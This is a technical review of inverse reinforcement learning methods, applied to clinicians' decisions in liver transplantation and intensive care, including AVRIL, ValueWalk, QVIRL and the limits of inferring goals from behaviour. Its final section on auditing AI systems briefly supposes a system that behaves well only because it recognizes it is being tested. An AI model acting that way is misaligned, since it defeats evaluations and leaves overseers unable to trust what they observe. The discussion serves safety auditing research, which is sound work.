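To trace how beliefs changed, Chan and colleagues examined the weights inferred for the training centre every two years. The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) score, which measures how sick a patient is, was the main consideration in accepting an offer when it came into use in 2002. Its weight then fell and the policy stabilized. Chan and colleagues explain that clinicians grew reluctant to rely on a single score, and that some declined offers even for very sick patients in the hope of a better match.

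They also found that after the centre declined an offer, the model's decision boundary moved further towards acceptance if the patient then did badly than if he did well. One would expect this from clinicians who regret a refusal. However, the evidence is a plot of the shifts at one centre, and Chan and colleagues don't compare the model with a version that has no access to outcomes. The higher AUROC could therefore come from other information in the memory. For example, if a centre turns down the same poor liver for several patients in a row, the last refusal helps to predict the next one even if nobody has learned anything.

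This problem is more serious in three further datasets, which have no recorded outcomes, so Chan and colleagues used the patient's next state instead. The model's AUROC was 0.686 ± 0.092 for antibiotics in intensive care and 0.965 ± 0.031 for oxygen therapy on general wards. But in these data the previous case is usually the same patient a few hours earlier, so the memory can record whether the patient was already on oxygen. A fixed policy that uses the patient's history could do the same.

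### Other explanations for the same record

Mutual observability rules out hidden confounding, but clinicians often know things that the data leave out. The liver data also include information that the surgeon can't have when she decides. Many of the variables describe the patient "at transplant", and one is the time between the liver's removal from the donor and its transplantation. If she declines the offer, the patient has no such time for that liver. Chan and colleagues don't explain how they filled in these values for declined offers. If the values differ systematically between accepted and declined offers, they could help any of the methods predict her decision.

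Survival has a similar timing problem, because the model updates the memory with the last patient's outcome before the next decision, but a surgeon may not learn that outcome for years. Chan and colleagues reply that the strongest signal is usually a death soon after the decision. Even that signal may arrive too late. If the 114,314 records cover 25 years, the centre had a new one about every two hours, and a patient who died within a week could have been alive for the next 80 decisions. The model would then explain those decisions by an event that hadn't happened yet.

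Chan and colleagues defend perceived optimality by saying that a violation in medicine would imply malicious intent. This seems too strong. A surgeon might decline a liver because she believes it would give her patient one more year of life but give the next patient on the list five. She might also decline it because her patient is afraid of the operation. In both cases the model would infer that she expects the transplant to do harm, because it can't represent any other goal. A doctor might also try a treatment partly to find out how well it works. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't handle such exploration, but they consider it rare in the medical settings they have in mind. They suggest adding the value of information to the outcome in future work.

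The liver data also describe centres, not individual clinicians. Suppose one surgeon always accepts 80% of offers and another always accepts 20%. If the first handles three quarters of the offers one year and one quarter the next, the centre's acceptance rate falls from 65% to 35%, even though neither surgeon's own rate has changed. Chan and colleagues say that they are modelling a centre's general policy, and that the method would work equally well for individuals if the data identified them. But when the data describe only the centre, it is hard to say whose memory the model has inferred.

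Changes in the patients can also look like learning. Suppose a surgeon has always considered severity up to a MELD score of 25 and ignored any increase beyond that. If most of her patients score below 25 at first and above 25 later, a linear model will find that the weight on MELD has fallen. This may have happened in the liver study, since Hüyük and colleagues mention that patients generally became much sicker over the years. Chan and colleagues justify the linear model by arguing that doctors are unlikely to think in more complicated terms, but a simple cut-off is enough to cause the problem.

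They accept that their method gives only "one plausible explanation" of the decisions and can't establish what went on in anyone's mind. They also warn that people could misuse such methods to attribute intentions unfairly. So the falling weight on MELD is a reason to ask clinicians whether they came to trust the score less, but it is not strong evidence that they did.

### Other methods for decision-makers who are still learning

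Hüyük and colleagues had already tried to infer changing beliefs without using outcomes. They modelled the decision-maker as facing a *contextual bandit*, a problem in which cases arrive one at a time, unaffected by earlier actions, and the decision-maker has to learn which actions are rewarding. Their method uses only the cases and actions to infer how much weight the decision-maker gave to each feature at each step. They left out survival because using it would require strong assumptions about how a death changes someone's beliefs. Chan and colleagues instead use a flexible network to learn this from the data, but the network needs a lot of data and may overfit.

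One version of the earlier method assumes that the decision-maker updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. The other assumes only that her beliefs usually change gradually. Hüyük and colleagues compared them on simulated learners, measuring error as the total difference between the true and inferred weights. For three learners that used Bayesian updates, the Bayesian version had errors of 0.12 to 0.14, while an ordinary IRL method that assumes fixed beliefs had errors of 0.21 to 0.25. The Bayesian assumption was wrong for a learner that changed abruptly halfway through, and there the Bayesian version's error was 0.23, practically the same as giving every feature equal weight (0.24). The gradual version had an error of 0.15 for that learner.

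They also applied the gradual version to 2,500 real donor livers, comparing each recipient with two other patients on the waiting list. Creatinine and INR, a measure of blood clotting, have the largest weights in the MELD formula. Their inferred importance rose after 2002, fell towards the end of the decade as more patients received exceptions to the MELD ranking, and rose again after a cap on exceptions in 2015. The algorithm had no information about these events, so this is good evidence that it can detect real changes in clinical practice. But these events were changes in the rules, and clinicians who followed the new rules would have produced the same pattern even if their beliefs had not changed.

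In Chan's study, by contrast, the weight on MELD was highest when the score was introduced and then fell. The two results are compatible, because one concerns who receives a liver nationally and the other concerns whether a single centre accepts an offer.

Hüyük and colleagues warn that users should decide which changes to look for before running the method, and that searching the results for trends to explain would not be valid. Their own analysis does this to some extent. Bilirubin is also part of MELD, but its importance didn't rise until 2008. After seeing this result, they suggest that bilirubin's smaller weight in the formula may have hidden its importance until patients became sicker.

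Most later work focuses less on the learner's beliefs than on its goals or eventual behaviour. Sivakumar, Shen, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Non-stationary Learning Agents*, bundle neighbouring trajectories and fit one policy to each bundle, assuming that the learner changes little within it. They then use these policies to estimate the learner's reward function. Larger bundles provide more data for each policy but make the assumption less plausible. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *IBCB*, consider learners that update after each batch of cases. They reduce the inference to a quadratic programme, a standard and fairly easy optimization problem, and report that their method runs much faster than several imitation methods and performs better on unfamiliar data.

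In *Inverse Contextual Bandits Without Rewards*, Kong and colleagues (2026) discard the early decisions and imitate the later ones. They must balance removing decisions made when the learner knew little against keeping enough data. They derive a bound that describes this trade-off, and show that an observer who never sees the rewards can still reduce the error roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so that four times as much data halves it. This is useful for copying a learner that eventually settles down, but it discards the period of learning that Chan wanted to explain. In liver transplantation, where the rules changed in 2002 and again in 2015, it is also not obvious when that period ends.

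## Explaining decisions by goals, and what this shows about human values

In the liver study, Chan and colleagues assumed that surgeons wanted their patients to live longer and inferred what the surgeons believed. A year earlier, *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) introduced AVRIL (Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning), which instead infers what doctors are trying to achieve, in effect assuming that they know how patients respond to treatment.

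### Why many goals fit the same behaviour

Suppose a doctor always chooses the treatment that gives her patients the most days of good health. One reward function that explains her choices gives 1 for every day a patient is well and 0 for every day the patient is ill. Another gives 9 when an ill patient recovers, −9 when a well patient relapses, and 0 when nothing changes. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, both reward functions lead to the same choices, even though the second seems to describe someone who cares about improvement and is indifferent to health itself.

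To get from the first to the second, give each state a number Φ, here 10 for well and 0 for ill, and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each day:

- recovery: 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9
- relapse: 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −9
- staying well: 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0
- staying ill: 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0

Over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the first state, which no treatment can change. Adding these terms is called *potential shaping*. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when one can be converted into the other through potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and changes that preserve the expected reward of every action in every state.

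If the analyst assumes the doctor always acts optimally, even more reward functions fit. A reward of 0 everywhere makes every action optimal, so it explains any record. More records of the same kind don't solve this problem.

### Keeping a distribution over rewards

Some IRL methods choose one reward function by a fixed criterion, such as how much better it rates the observed behaviour than the alternatives. Chan and van der Schaar object that this can discard the true reward function. *Bayesian IRL* instead starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible reward functions, and updates it with the records of behaviour to get a *posterior*.

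Suppose there are only two candidates, equally probable at first. Under the first, the doctor would treat a certain patient with probability 0.9, and under the second, with probability 0.6. If she sees two such patients and treats both, the probability of that record is 0.81 under the first candidate and 0.36 under the second. The first candidate's probability therefore rises to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.36) = 0.69, and the second's falls to 0.31.

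Finding the 0.9 and the 0.6 is the hard part. A doctor who ventilates a patient today is thinking about the rest of his stay, so her choice depends on the *Q-value* of each action, the expected total of discounted rewards from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. The usual formula with the consistency parameter β then turns Q-values into probabilities. Calculating Q-values from a reward function means solving a planning problem, and the original form of Bayesian IRL has to solve a new one for every candidate reward function it tries. In Chan and van der Schaar's experiments, training a network once took minutes, and at five minutes each, 5,000 candidates would take about 17 days.

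### How AVRIL works

Going from Q-values to rewards is much easier. If the action taken today has a Q-value of 5 and tomorrow's has a Q-value of 4, then with γ = 0.9 the reward for today must be

Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′) = 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4,

where s and a are today's state and action, and s′ and a′ are tomorrow's. AVRIL trains two neural networks together, one for the Q-values and one for the mean and variance of a normal distribution q over the reward in each state. For every recorded step, the training objective adds up three terms:

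log P(a | s) − KL(q(R) ‖ p(R)) + λ log q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′)).

The first term rewards Q-values that make the doctor's actual actions probable. On its own, it would be behavioural cloning.

In the second term, p is the prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is 0 when they are identical. This term keeps the reward distribution close to the prior unless the records contain evidence for moving it.

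The last term connects the two networks by making the implied reward likely under q. If q has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, an implied reward of 1.4 has a log density of −0.5. If the mean is 0 instead, the log density drops to −4.1. The analyst chooses λ, the weight on this term.

Adding 100 to every Q-value would not change the predicted actions, but it would raise the implied reward in the example from 1.4 to 105 − 0.9 × 104 = 11.4, which is very improbable under the prior. AVRIL therefore resolves some of the ambiguity by preferring rewards close to 0. Under the same prior, a reward of 1 per healthy day would be more probable than rewards of 9 and −9 for recovery and relapse. That preference comes from the analyst's prior, since the doctor's behaviour is the same under both.

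AVRIL works offline and never solves a planning problem for a candidate reward, but it relies on an approximation that Chan and van der Schaar call "theoretically suspect". Each reward function has its own Q-values, so a distribution over rewards should come with a distribution over Q-values, but AVRIL learns only one set. Chan and van der Schaar have no guarantee of how close its answer is to the true posterior, and suggest studying this in future work.

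### Results in intensive care

Chan and van der Schaar tested AVRIL on MIMIC-III, a public dataset of intensive-care records, treating each day as one step. The first task was to predict whether a patient was on a ventilator. The second also covered antibiotics, which gives four possible actions.

| Method | Ventilation: accuracy | Ventilation: AUROC | With antibiotics: accuracy | With antibiotics: AUROC |
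|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVRIL | 0.891 | 0.917 | 0.754 | 0.884 |
| Energy-based distribution matching | 0.882 | 0.920 | 0.716 | 0.873 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.873 | 0.916 | 0.700 | 0.864 |
| New policy trained on AVRIL's reward | 0.875 | 0.904 | 0.718 | 0.864 |

Energy-based distribution matching, the leading offline imitation method at the time, has a slightly higher AUROC than AVRIL for ventilation, but AVRIL does best on the harder task. So inferring a reward did not make the predictions worse, and may have improved them. However, one of the inputs is the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, which staff often set on the ventilator, so all the methods may partly be detecting who is already on a ventilator.

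The last row of the table tests the reward that AVRIL inferred. Chan and van der Schaar trained a new policy to maximize this reward, and the policy predicted the doctors' actions about as well as behavioural cloning. They take this as evidence that the reward is appropriate. The result does show that the reward contains most of the information needed to reproduce the doctors' behaviour. But a reward of 1 for whatever a doctor usually does, and 0 for everything else, would also pass the test without revealing anything about the doctor's goals.

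In one of the rewards Chan and van der Schaar inferred, the value of ventilating an otherwise average patient rises as blood oxygen falls below the intensive-care average. This makes medical sense, but doctors don't value ventilation for its own sake, so this reward too looks more like a description of their rule than of their goal. Chan and van der Schaar also fitted a reward that depends only on the patient's state, as a weighted sum of measurements, which is closer to a goal. Blood pressure had the most influence on this reward, but in a weighted sum, higher blood pressure is either always better or always worse, whereas doctors worry when it is too high or too low.

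### Is the uncertainty right?

Chan and van der Schaar tested AVRIL against a known reward in a *gridworld*, a board of squares on which a simulated agent moves. Theirs had 100 squares, and only one corner carried a reward. AVRIL gave that corner the highest mean reward, but it also gave 80% as much to a square two steps away and 50% as much to another, though neither carried a reward. Its uncertainty was generally highest where the demonstrator had rarely or never been. In medicine, high uncertainty can warn a user that the records contain little information about a certain kind of patient.

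*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) later found that AVRIL's reward estimates were much too certain. The paper introduced ValueWalk, which also calculates rewards from Q-values but draws thousands of samples of both, so that it can approach the true posterior. The two methods were compared on a board of nine squares, where the goal had a reward of 10 and an obstacle had a reward of −30. AVRIL's distributions were so narrow that they made both true values extremely improbable. It rated the obstacle about the same as most other squares, because the demonstrator had avoided it and AVRIL learns only from the steps in the records. Bajgar and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair in one respect, since ValueWalk was given the rules for how moves worked. A version of AVRIL with the same information did identify the obstacle.

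ValueWalk's more accurate posterior also shows how ambiguous even this tiny problem is. The reward at the goal could have been slightly negative, because an agent might go there to end the game and escape worse squares.

In August 2026, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues reported a larger test in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They ran AVRIL and their own new method, QVIRL, on 100 random gridworlds of 64 squares, with five short demonstrations each. QVIRL is similar to AVRIL but learns a distribution over Q-values. A 90% interval should contain the true reward about 90% of the time. QVIRL's intervals did so 90% of the time, ValueWalk's 89%, and AVRIL's only 52%.

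They also scored an agent that acted on the average inferred reward, with 0 for random moves and 100 for the best policy. ValueWalk scored 75, QVIRL 71 and AVRIL −22, which is worse than moving at random. The developers of a competing method produced these figures, but they tuned λ in AVRIL's favour, using ValueWalk's output on separate gridworlds.

They found that a low λ left AVRIL's distribution at the prior and a high λ shrank it almost to a single value. The objective may explain why. In a state where the implied reward is exactly 0, and for λ between 0 and 1, the last two terms are highest when the variance of q is 1 − λ, which is 0.5 for λ = 0.5 and 0.1 for λ = 0.9. This variance is the same for ten such steps as for ten thousand, because every step adds both terms. In proper Bayesian inference, the variance would depend on the amount of evidence.

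AVRIL is still much faster. On three standard control games, it trained in 1 to 5 minutes, while ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours. Both came close to the expert's performance with 15 demonstrations, although ValueWalk needed fewer. AVRIL may therefore be a reasonable choice for imitation, but its uncertainty estimates are a poor guide to how well the demonstrator's goals are known.

### Goals, beliefs and errors

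Even a perfect posterior would depend on assumptions about how people turn goals into actions. Suppose the doctor on the ward thinks oxygen has a 30% chance of preventing a transfer to intensive care. She values avoiding the transfer at 10 and counts the discomfort of the mask as 1. To her, giving oxygen is worth 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 more than waiting. With β = 1, she gives it with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + 1) ≈ 0.88.

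Suppose she believes the chance is only 10%, but values avoiding the transfer at 30. The difference is still 2, so the probability is still 0.88. Or she may believe the chance is 30% but care half as much about everything, with values of 5 and 0.5. The difference is then only 1, but if she is also more consistent, with β = 2, the probability is again 0.88.

The doctor's choices depend on her goals, her beliefs and her tendency to make errors, none of which is recorded. Inferring one of these requires assumptions about the others. AVRIL fixes β and uses the recorded next states to estimate the effects of each action. If the true chance is 30% but the doctor believes it is 10%, this approach would estimate that she values avoiding a transfer at 10 when she values it at 30, even if β and the penalty for discomfort are correct. Inverse online learning fixes the goal and attributes the remaining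 differences to beliefs. POETREE infers neither goals nor beliefs. Its output would show only that she gives oxygen to such patients 88% of the time, which is correct in all three cases.

Skalse and Abate ask when a wrong assumption about behaviour does harm. They call a model robust to a particular mistake if, given unlimited data from people whose behaviour departs from the model in that way, it always infers a reward equivalent to the true one. They prove that a model is robust exactly when people behave as it would predict after some harmless change to the reward. If "harmless" means that the ranking of policies stays the same, the model is robust to a wrong β, because that affects only the scale of the inferred reward.

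A reward inferred with the wrong discount factor can fail this test. Suppose a treatment has a downside of 1 today and a benefit tomorrow that the doctor values at 1.5, but her discount factor γ is only 0.5. She values the treatment at 0.5 × 1.5 − 1 = −0.25, so she usually declines it. An analyst who assumes a γ of 0.9 would infer a benefit of about 0.83 from the same choices, since 0.9 × 0.83 − 1 is also about −0.25. Someone planning on her behalf with a γ of 0.9 would give the treatment if they used the true benefit, because 0.9 × 1.5 − 1 is positive, but would decline it if they used the inferred one.

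### Can a simpler explanation settle it?

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider the extreme case of this problem, in which an observer already knows a person's policy perfectly. They describe the person as a reward function plus a *planner*, the process that turns the reward into a policy, including all biases and mistakes. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward and always output the policy.

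Such a planner is implausible as a theory of a doctor, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A sensible account of a person needs a long program because it has to separate her many biases from her goals. Some useless accounts are shorter, such as one that pairs a reward of 1 for whatever she does with a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

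An account with the opposite goals is also about as simple as the sensible one, because it differs only by a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner. A doctor who wants her patients to recover and plans well behaves exactly like one who wants them to die and gets every decision backwards.

The argument about simplicity is less rigorous than the first theorem. It depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that defining a reasonable language is an open problem. But a language designed to make the sensible account short would be hard to defend unless one already knew which account was sensible.

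They conclude that IRL needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about people's goals or planning that observation alone can't supply. But they point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must already share such assumptions, and researchers could try to build these into a method. Some have modelled specific biases, such as overvaluing the near future, and others have tried to learn the planner from data.

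Another option is to collect different evidence. Some methods ask people which of two demonstrations they prefer, and a hospital could ask doctors how likely they think a treatment is to work. In the oxygen example, a truthful answer of 10% would rule out two of the three explanations. But answering a question is also behaviour, and people can misreport what they believe or want. The analyst still has to assume how the answers relate to people's actual beliefs and wants, although that assumption may be easier to defend than assuming that doctors know exactly how every patient will respond.

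### Auditing AI systems

Chan connects his research to AI safety in *Alex Chan*, a profile published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. He writes that he wants to "learn about and audit the decision making systems in agents". Understanding an AI system's goals and incentives, he argues, would let people intervene more effectively when its behaviour seemed likely to cause serious harm. He adds that a more powerful system could do the same damage with a smaller difference between its aims and ours.

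Auditing an AI system is in some ways easier than learning human values. An auditor mainly needs to predict what the system will do. Whether a harmful habit comes from a goal or a mistake matters less, because the auditor wants to know about it either way. Someone who wants to learn human values has to tell goals from mistakes, or a machine that serves those values will treat people's mistakes as things they want.

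An auditor can also collect better data from a program than from a doctor. A developer can run the program on the same case a thousand times, changing one input and resetting its memory each time, which a hospital can't do with its doctors and patients. This removes some of the problems with the hospital studies, such as hidden confounding and beliefs that change between cases.

It doesn't remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. An audit may produce identical records for a system that behaves well because it shares its developers' goals and one that behaves well only because it recognizes a test. IRL would then infer the same reward for both, and the prediction based on that reward would fail for the second system once the tests were over. To tell the two apart, an auditor would need evidence beyond the test records, such as the system's internal workings or its behavior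 in situations it can't distinguish from real use.

Accurate uncertainty estimates would help with both tasks. Bajgar and colleagues cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that AI systems should start out uncertain about human preferences and learn about them from human behaviour. In their 2026 gridworld experiments, each method could choose the squares from which the expert would demonstrate next. QVIRL's requests were almost as informative as ValueWalk's. AVRIL stopped improving after ten requests, probably because its uncertainty estimates were no longer highest for the squares where it had most to learn.
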